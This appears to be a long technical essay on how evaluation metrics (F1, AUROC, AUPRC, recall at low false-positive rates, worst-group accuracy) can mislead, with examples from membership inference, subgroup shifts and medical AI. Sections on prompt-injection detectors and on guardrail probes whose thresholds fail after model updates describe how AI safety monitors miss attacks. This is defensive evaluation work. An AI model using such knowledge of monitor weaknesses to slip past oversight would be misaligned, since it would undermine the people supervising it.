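F1 can also give a high score to a model that gives the same answer every time. If a model flags every case, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence *p*. The harmonic mean of the two is

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

A classifier that labels every case positive has an F1 score of only 0.02 when 1% of cases are positive, but 0.67 when half are. A classifier that can't tell positives from negatives can therefore get a fairly high F1 score on tests whose builders included many positives.

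In R-Judge, a language model judges whether each of 571 stored records of AI agents at work is unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports R-Judge results for 21 models that gave valid answers. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

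F1 also gave nearly the same score to two models that behave in opposite ways. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B passed only 4% of them, but its F1 is also about 0.70, as calculated from the balanced accuracy that Wang and colleagues report, because it flagged almost every record and so missed almost no unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy separates the two models clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the same answer for every record would score 0.50.

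The result also depends on which class the test's builders call positive. If "safe" were the positive class in R-Judge, the program that always answers "unsafe" would score zero, and one that always answers "safe" would score 0.64.

### The case for AUPRC

For about a decade, many researchers have preferred AUPRC to AUROC when positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) is an influential source for this preference.

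They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8. The "good early retrieval" classifier places many positives at the very top of its ranking but leaves others near the bottom. The "poor early retrieval" classifier leaves few positives near the bottom but mixes negatives in among the top cases. The recall of each follows from the score distributions in the simulation:

| False-positive rate | Recall, good early retrieval | Recall, poor early retrieval |
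|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 4% |
| 10% | 56% | 34% |
| 30% | 74% | 76% |
| 50% | 84% | 94% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, one classifier finds eight times as many positives as the other, but AUROC does not show this difference. AUPRC ranks the first classifier higher, which suits a laboratory that can test only its top few candidates. A screening programme that must catch at least 90% of cases and can tolerate many false alarms would do better with the second.

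Saito and Rehmsmeier also argued that readers misjudge ROC curves. The classifier with poor early retrieval finds 500 of 1,000 positives at one point on its curve, with a false-positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, that rate produces 160 false alarms and a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, it produces 1,600 false alarms and precision falls to about 25%, but the ROC curve stays the same.

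AUROC and AUPRC also produced different rankings of real software. Saito and Rehmsmeier retested tools that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. On a test with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had a higher AUROC than MiRFinder (0.886 to 0.772), but MiRFinder's AUPRC was about twice RNAmicro's (0.106 to 0.054). On another test, MiRFinder had a slightly higher AUROC than miPred (0.992 to 0.991) but a lower AUPRC (0.945 to 0.976).

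### The case against AUPRC

These reversals show that the two areas weight errors differently, but not which one is right. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out the difference exactly. Set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn, and average over the positives:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

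AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

At a high threshold the model flags few cases, so each false positive lowers precision more. AUPRC therefore depends mostly on errors near the top of the ranking.

Suppose a model ranks ten cases from highest to lowest score, with positives in second and seventh place. Swapping either positive with the negative just above it corrects one misordered pair and raises AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69. AUPRC (calculated as average precision) rises from 0.39 to 0.64 if the positive in second place moves to first, but only to 0.42 if the one in seventh place moves to sixth.

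McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on the consequences of errors rather than on imbalance. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more harmful error and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend AUROC either when nobody yet knows how harmful each error is or when misses do serious harm, as in early cancer screening. Neither metric suits screening well, though AUROC is the better of the two. By their own argument, a suitable metric would give extra weight to positives with low scores, but AUROC weights all mistakes equally.

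AUPRC can also reverse a ranking on a slice where events are less common. McDermott and colleagues consider two groups of cases and assume the model is calibrated for the group with fewer events, meaning that 5% of the cases it gives a 5% risk are positive. They prove that as events in that group become rarer, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only cases from the other group. This is because a calibrated model gives low scores to most cases in the group with fewer events, and AUPRC puts little weight on low scores.

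They then simulated what happens when a developer chooses models this way. One group had a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%. At each step, a program made 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the one with the best overall score. When the program chose by AUROC, both groups' results improved. When it chose by AUPRC, results improved in the high-prevalence group, but AUROC fell in the low-prevalence group.

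The evidence from real data is weaker. Results on four public datasets, divided by sex and by race, were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the gap in prevalence grew, but the effects were mild, and the rank correlation of 0.905 comes from only eight comparisons. This bias does not always work against safety-critical cases. If those cases come from an intensive-care ward with many events, AUPRC will favour that ward, and performance on the general wards may suffer.

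McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is the better metric for imbalanced data, and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

### Where the dispute stands

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They tested three classifiers on data with 1, 10 and 50% positives. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same, while its AUPRC changed drastically. They found no simple way to correct AUPRC for prevalence, so a team can't fairly compare AUPRCs from two hospitals with different rates of disease. F1 and the Matthews coefficient also change with prevalence. In an example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, F1 drops from 0.60 to 0.43 when the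 share of positives falls from a half to a quarter, even though recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed.

Richardson and colleagues answer the objection that AUROC cannot tell the two early-retrieval classifiers apart. They say researchers can calculate the area under only the part of the curve they care about, such as false-positive rates below 10%. This *partial AUROC* separates the two classifiers and still does not change with prevalence. It also showed a larger difference between two real programs that predict which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Their full AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.87, but their partial AUROCs differed by 0.07.

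Adding negatives to a test set leaves AUROC unchanged only if they resemble the existing ones. Richardson and colleagues found that adding very easy negatives raises AUROC but leaves AUPRC unchanged. For example, if a model has an AUROC of 0.80 on a test set with 1,000 negatives, and 9,000 obviously harmless negatives are added that all score below every positive, its AUROC rises to 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98, although the model is no better at the difficult cases.

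Van Calster and colleagues say there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that critics confuse how rare an event is with how harmful it is to miss, and that AUROC was never meant to reflect the harm errors cause. Their argument supports using AUROC to measure how well a model ranks cases, but it also means that a high AUROC cannot show which model does less harm.

*VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, still repeats the older advice, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both metrics. It objects that a small false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms, so AUROC does not control the share of flags that are wrong. AUPRC takes that share into account, but it measures how low the share can go at each level of recall.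 The paper's own metric caps the share and measures how much recall a model can reach under that cap, which is closer to what a team with limited time for false alarms needs to know.

### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Privacy researchers moved away from averages for a different reason. *Membership inference* methods try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the record is a hospital file, a correct answer can reveal that someone was a patient there. Researchers used to score these methods mostly by balanced accuracy or AUROC.

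Lecture slides from Northeastern University show why that is a problem. One method identifies 0.1% of the records perfectly and guesses on the rest, so it is right 0.1% + 99.9%/2 = 50.05% of the time. A second method is right 50.05% of the time on any record. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone with certainty. If the second method's accuracy rose to 51%, it would rank above the first but still reveal very little about any one person.

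*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier methods did badly by this standard. The paper's own method, LiRA, had ten times the recall of earlier methods at low false-positive rates. It also beat them on the older metrics, so its lead is not a ranking reversal.

Later work gives clearer examples of what the averages hide. In *ImpMIA* (2025), a new method and an older one called GradNorm had similar AUROC scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the new method found 2.76% of the training records and GradNorm found 0.11%, a 25-fold difference. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) tested a simple method that uses only the size of the model's error on a record. Its AUROC was 0.61, well above chance, but it was close to random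 guessing at low false-positive rates.

Recall at a low false-positive rate is now the main measure in much of this field. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it and partial AUROC as primary metrics, and reports full AUROC only for comparison with earlier work. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting recall at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1% alongside AUROC if the test is large enough. With 1,000 negatives, a rate of 0.1% allows only one false positive, so one unusual record can decide the result.

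The new standard has critics too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found LiRA much less effective and less reproducible under realistic conditions than earlier results had suggested. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't account for prevalence. A training set is usually a small part of the population, so most of the records a method flags as members may still not be in the training set.

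Recall at a low false-positive rate is also the wrong measure for comparing models when misses are the more serious error. ADNEX has a false-positive rate of 36% at its recommended threshold, so its recall at 1% would describe a use that no surgeon intends. For screening tasks, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) instead fixes a low miss rate and measures the share of negatives that the method classifies correctly.

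### What a 1% false-positive rate means in practice

The precision of a model in use follows from its recall, its false-positive rate and the prevalence *p*:

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate).

Suppose a company screens a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful, with a detector that has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 950/10,940, or about 8.7%, so reviewers would find more than ten false alarms for every harmful message. On a test set that is half harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 99%.

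| False-positive rate | False alarms per million messages | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

A company with enough staff to review only 2,000 messages per million needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. It should compare detectors at that rate, because the detector with the best recall at 1% may not have the best recall at 0.1%. The table holds recall fixed, but raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms usually lowers its recall.

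### Detectors for prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attempt to make a language model follow instructions its operator did not authorise, for example by hiding them in a web page the model reads. Companies use classifiers to flag such text. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared these classifiers on prompts from sources that were not in the training data. They trained each classifier on three splits of the training data and averaged the results.

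The table shows two pairs of detectors. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. A detector that always gives the same answer can't get a high macro-F1, because its F1 is zero for the class it never predicts.

| Test and detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Macro-F1 | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions: two-stage detector | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.716 | 0% |
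| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions: word counts with hand-written rules | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.563 | 11% |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes: word counts only | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 23% |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes: DeBERTa | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.731 | 35% |

The two-stage detector scores a prompt by its meaning and passes uncertain cases to another model. It leads on all three headline scores, but it caught no harmful prompts on any of the three splits when its false positive rate was capped at 1%. At least 1% of the harmless prompts must therefore have scored as high as the highest-scoring harmful ones.

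On the lookalike test, whose harmless prompts contain suspicious wording, word counts beat DeBERTa, a neural network for classifying text, on the three headline scores. DeBERTa had higher recall at a 1% false positive limit, but this result is much less certain because its recall had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the splits. The test has only 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows three false positives. At a 10% limit, word counts had higher recall, 75% to DeBERTa's 64%.

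AUROC sometimes ranks models in the same order as recall at low false-positive rates. On the test with ordinary instructions, RoBERTa, another neural network, beat DeBERTa on both, with an AUROC of 0.868 against 0.854 and recall of 44% against 34%. DeBERTa's macro-F1 was very slightly higher.

Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains why some detectors rank prompts well overall but do badly under strict limits on false positives. But calibration can't explain low recall at a fixed false-positive rate on the same test, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves that recall unchanged. Those detectors rank prompts badly in the small part of the ranking where a strict filter operates. Poor calibration can explain why a threshold chosen on one dataset fails on another.

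The choice of harmless prompts also affects a detector's score. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, caught 33% of injections at a 5% false-positive rate on a conventional test, but only 0.3% on the test with lookalikes. A buyer whose users often write about computer security would learn little from the conventional result.

### A guardrail whose threshold goes out of date

A suitable threshold may not stay suitable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

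Across 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can push many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% would cut the precision of a detector with 95% recall from 8.7% to about 0.6%.

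The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. These failures were much more common in the first group of updates (eight of nine) than in the second (three of nine). The groups differed in both update type and prompt format, so Shire and Kim could not identify the cause.

A team that monitors AUROC would miss nearly all of these failures. In Shire and Kim's measurements at many layers of the first group's language models, a rule based on changes in AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Rescoring stored harmless prompts and estimating the rate from the new scores detected 92% of those cases and correctly cleared 90% of the rest.

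Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts is also a simple repair. It required no new labels and brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group. To measure how many harmful prompts the probe still catches at the new threshold, the team needs labelled harmful prompts.

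## How often does a higher average score go with worse results on a subgroup?

Nobody has measured how often this happens in general. Researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and checked whether those with higher average accuracy also do better on new data or on particular subgroups. On many standard tests they do. The known exceptions mostly involve shortcuts, which are features that usually go with the right answer in the training data but lead to wrong answers on other cases.

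### A shortcut that fails on a small group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

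Suppose 95% of birds appear on their usual background. A model that uses only the background classifies 95% of images correctly, and one that uses only the bird classifies 90% correctly, whatever the background. The first has the higher average, but it gets every bird on an unusual background wrong. In a place where only half the birds appear on their usual background, the first model's accuracy drops to 50% and the second's stays at 90%.

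Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training images, so a group of 56 images has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the error on the group with the highest error, which requires a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Of CelebA's 162,770 training images, 1,387 showed men with blond hair.

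The table gives accuracy on new images. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst.

| Dataset and settings | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
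| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted the training images almost perfectly, which left group DRO with almost no error to reduce. The weakness on small groups appeared only on new images. A strong penalty on large network weights, or stopping training early, prevented this fit. Ordinary training then traded performance on the small groups for a high average, while group DRO did not.

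Three of the six rows are clear ranking reversals: both early-stopping rows and CelebA with a strong penalty. In that last case, group DRO is at least 86.7% accurate on every group, including the one where ordinary training is only 37.8% accurate, but its average is 2.3 points lower. If that group is blond men, they make up about 0.85% of images, so a 49-point gain on them adds only 0.4 points to the average, which is outweighed by a loss of about 2.7 points on everyone else.

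On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, group DRO did better on both measures, so protecting a small group does not always lower the average. Waterbirds is also an artificial dataset with a deliberate shortcut, so its results show that reversals can be very large but not how common they are.

### Evidence that better models stay better

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on new examples from its training source and on *shifted* data, such as photographs from other places or years. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

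On many datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a rising line when their accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on the original test. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on the original test explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected one. The figure was 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images, where the new score measured accuracy on a subgroup: images from later years in the worst-performing region of the world.

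A strong correlation still leaves room for individual reversals. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the chance that two randomly chosen models change places is

arccos(*r*)/π.

This gives about 2% for the ImageNet models. For models that identify animals in camera-trap photographs, it gives 11% among those trained first on ImageNet and 24% among those trained from scratch, whose correlation was weaker. Models with nearly equal scores swap ranks more often than these averages suggest, and buyers usually choose between such models.

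Miller and colleagues also found datasets where the linear relationship did not hold. Camelyon17 tests how well models detect breast cancer in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

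### Where the pattern breaks

Camelyon17 showed no clear trend in that study, but Teney, Oh and colleagues found a negative one in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among the versions of nearly every network, those with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one, although accuracy on familiar hospitals varied only slightly. The decline was much clearer among another 24,000 models that they trained to rely on different features from one another.

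Earlier researchers could easily have missed this negative trend. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only models trained for ten passes. The networks differed so much in overall performance at the new hospital that pooling hid the trend within each one, much as pooling networks of different depths reversed the trends in Martin and Mahoney's contest data. Many researchers also discard every model that does not score near the top on familiar data, which removes those that could reveal a trade-off.

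Teney and colleagues then tried five more datasets, chosen without knowing what pattern to expect, and found negative trends of varying strength in four. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on a task of classifying scientific abstracts from later years. On school yearbook portraits, the trade-off was small and appeared only among the most accurate models. On hospital readmissions, the two accuracies mostly rose together. Researchers use these datasets because they are hard to generalise to, so four out of five is not an estimate of how often reversals occur in practice. Teney and colleagues say that frequency is difficult to estimate.

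They also prove that, in a simple linear model, adding a feature that predicts the answer in the training data always reduces error on familiar data. It increases error elsewhere if the feature's relation to the answer changes enough there. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

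*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a crescent-shaped relationship between accuracy on majority subgroups and accuracy on minority subgroups. A developer who assumes the relationship is linear will tend to overestimate how well a model does when minority cases become more common, especially if the training data contain shortcuts.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used fake-news dataset. A neural network had an F1 of 0.9999 on validation articles but 0.26 on articles about topics it had not seen. It had learned to recognise signs of where an article came from. Much of the drop came from a badly placed threshold, since the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80. But the network also ranked articles less well on the new topics, where its AUPRC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for a much simpler linear model.

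### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers often do not know which groups to check. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested what developers can do in that case by training more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Without group labels, accuracy on the worst-performing group averaged 59.9% with ordinary training and 66.2% with the best method. The specialised methods helped mainly when models could rely on a shortcut or when a class was rare. They helped little when a type of case was rare in the training data, and gave no overall benefit when it was missing.

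How developers choose between versions of a model mattered more. Yang and colleagues tested several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an ideal rule that picks the version where that accuracy is highest.

| Choose the version with the highest… | Average of six datasets | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) |
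|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| F1 on the worst class | 5.1 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Choosing by overall accuracy led to by far the largest average loss of any rule, though on the cats and dogs dataset it was nearly as good as any other. The losses on CheXpert varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

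The best rule needs only the correct answer for each case, which developers already have. A class is one of the possible answers, such as "abnormal", while a group might be abnormal X-rays from patients of one sex. The rule probably works because the weakest group often belongs to the weakest class. It could easily miss poor results on a subset of cases that contains every class in the usual proportions, such as driving at night.

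On representative datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. These models may catch more cases in their weakest group partly by raising more false alarms.

Another approach is to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for this fail when a strong shortcut separates the subgroups. Hidden reversals are most likely in that situation. The same kind of estimate worked fairly well when the subgroups were ordinary object categories, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

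### Searching for a subset where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a rising line for a whole dataset could hide a falling line for part of it. Their method, OODSelect, needs no group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on new examples from the same source.
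2. Run every model on the shifted data and record which examples each gets right.
3. Choose how many examples the subset should contain, and give every example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, and the correlation across models between that accuracy and accuracy on familiar data.
5. Adjust the weights repeatedly to make the correlation as negative as possible, with a penalty that keeps the subset at the chosen size.

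The team repeated the search for many subset sizes. The table lists the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the conventional threshold for a correlation that is more than weak. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme scores affect it less.

| Shifted data | Models trained | Examples | Largest reversing subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
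|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.86 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
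| Camera-trap images | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking result comes from chest X-rays. Models were trained on four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth collection from another institution. Models that did better on X-rays from the first four collections also tended to do better on the fifth as a whole, but they tended to do worse on a subset containing 77% of its images. The paper gives the correlation for this subset as −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another. For a subset of 30,000 images, 42% of the total, it was −0.99.

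The trend on most of the images can differ from the overall trend if results on the remaining images change enough. If one model is a point more accurate than another over the whole collection but no better on the 77%, it must be at least 4.3 points better on the other 23%. Here the headline score hides a problem with most of the cases, whereas the emergencies in the earlier example were too few to affect it.

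Other datasets give weaker results. For the sketches, Salaudeen and colleagues found only a small subset, with a correlation of −0.30 and a standard error of 0.17. They say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, but the rank correlation on the listed subset is positive for both the sketches and hospital 5. A few unusual models may be producing the negative correlation in those two cases, so these results are poor evidence that models change order.

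### Would any search find a reversal?

A search through thousands of examples could pick ones that better models got wrong by chance. As the strongest control against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, adjusted the search using another 20%, and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. A chance pattern among the first models would not reappear in the last group. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was weaker but still negative even when the first and last groups contained entirely different types of network.

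Random subsets provide a second control. Their correlation stayed close to that of the full dataset unless they were very small, so using fewer examples does not by itself cause the reversal. Random subsets of 55,000 chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.84.

The third control selected the examples that the most models got wrong. On small subsets the correlations were near zero, probably because almost every model failed on all the examples, so there were no differences to correlate. Some larger subsets had negative correlations. The correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, and the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest tissue images from hospital 5. Difficulty therefore accounts for part of the pattern in some datasets, but on the chest X-rays OODSelect found much stronger reversals than difficulty alone produced.

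These controls answer the objection about chance, but the team held out only models, not images. The results therefore show that other models would rank in reverse order on the same X-rays, but not whether this would happen with the next 55,000 patients. To predict whether it would, a hospital would need a description of the affected patients that it could apply to new ones.

The available descriptions of the selected images are limited. One category of pleural condition, which affects the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays. The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but a seven-point difference in prevalence does not establish how models rank on all patients with the condition. When the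 team asked AI models to describe the selected photographs in other datasets, the answers were inconsistent.

The existence of a reversing subset is also less surprising than its size. The search leaves out examples that strong models get right and weak ones get wrong, and if it leaves out enough of them, the weak models may do better on the rest. It had to leave out 94% of the examples for the sketches, but only 23% for the chest X-rays.

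Shortcuts are one plausible cause, and wrong labels are another. If an abnormal X-ray is labeled "normal", a better model is more likely to contradict the label, and the test counts that as an error. But one result counts against wrong labels as the explanation: general vision-language models, which had no specific training on these tasks, showed strong positive correlations on the selected subsets, including 0.94 on the chest X-rays. If most of the labels were wrong, the better of these models should have scored worse too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are immune to shortcuts, because both sets of images may have been new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

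Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious in the published conference abstract about how general the problem is. They write that the positive correlation "can be" a result of pooling different kinds of examples, whereas in another version of the paper they write that it "often" is.

### Choosing between two particular models

A negative correlation between scores on familiar data and scores on a subset describes a tendency across a large group of models. The best model on familiar data could still be average, or even good, on the subset. Accounts of this research sometimes claim more than the correlations show. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the research, says that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. That may be true of some models, but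 a negative correlation does not prove it.

Under the formula for random pairs, the model with the higher familiar accuracy would do worse on the chest X-ray subset in about 70% of pairs if the correlation is −0.60, and in about 65% if it is −0.46. A buyer who always chose the lower-scoring model would therefore pick the worse model for the subset in roughly a third of pairs, and would usually get a model that is worse on the full collection.

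Even those percentages apply only to pairs drawn from the whole group, which ranged from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to much more capable ones. A hospital normally chooses among a few strong candidates, and the trend among them could be flatter, steeper or reversed. A correlation also does not measure how far apart two models are. They could change order because one is 0.1 points better on the subset or because it is 20 points better, and only a 20-point difference is likely to affect the choice.

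OODSelect also did not choose examples by how much harm an error would do. Its chest X-ray subset had almost the same share of normal X-rays as the full collection (39% compared with 38%), so there is no reason to treat the subset as safety-critical. A hospital worried about a dangerous condition should test its candidate models on patients who have it.

### Measuring how well an average represents its parts

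A benchmark's publisher could warn users when an average conceals large differences. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure for language-model tests called HARMONY. It groups questions on which a model behaves similarly, then checks how evenly the model performs across the groups. If group *i* has a share *wᵢ* of the questions and accuracy *aᵢ*, and the overall accuracy is μ, the group receives a weight *pᵢ* proportional to

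*wᵢ* × exp(−((*aᵢ* − μ)/*b*)²),

where *b* depends on how much accuracy typically varies between groups. A group far from the average therefore gets little weight. After scaling the weights of the *k* groups to add up to 1, HARMONY is their entropy divided by its maximum:

HARMONY = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *pₖ* ln *pₖ*)/ln *k*.

It equals 1 when all groups have equal weight and falls towards 0 as one group dominates.

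Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied HARMONY to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed very similar questions, more of them from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Scores often changed significantly on the low-HARMONY benchmarks but stayed much the same on the high-HARMONY ones. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were comparatively stable, but scores on PubMedQA, which tests medical research knowledge, shifted substantially. A model's PubMedQA score depends heavily on which topics the benchmark's builders happened to include most often.

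HARMONY is much less useful for rare, dangerous cases, because it weights groups by size. Suppose a test has nine groups that each contain 11% of the questions and a tenth group that contains 1%. A model with 90% accuracy on every group has a HARMONY of 0.97. If its accuracy on the smallest group falls to zero, HARMONY falls only to 0.95.

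## What has been found in medical AI?

Medical researchers have found many subsets of cases on which a strong model does badly, but few on which the ranking of two systems reverses. Finding a weak subset helps a hospital decide what to test next, but a reversal can change which system it should buy. The best-known examples either involve a single model or lack the figures needed to compare two. The clearest reversal between named systems appeared in November 2026, in a comparison of models that read chest X-rays.

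### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which a group of institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each of a patient's characteristics. On another dataset, the networks led by about 0.02. The project's researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

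They did so because of a third method, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data. One of its rules gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. But the records showed asthma patients' risk with intensive care, and the project needed an estimate of their risk without it, which was much higher.

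Suppose 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care, 11% of other patients die, and 30% of asthma patients would die if doctors sent them home. A model that predicts a 5% death rate for asthma patients matches the records. But if a hospital sends them home because of that prediction, their death rate rises to 30%.

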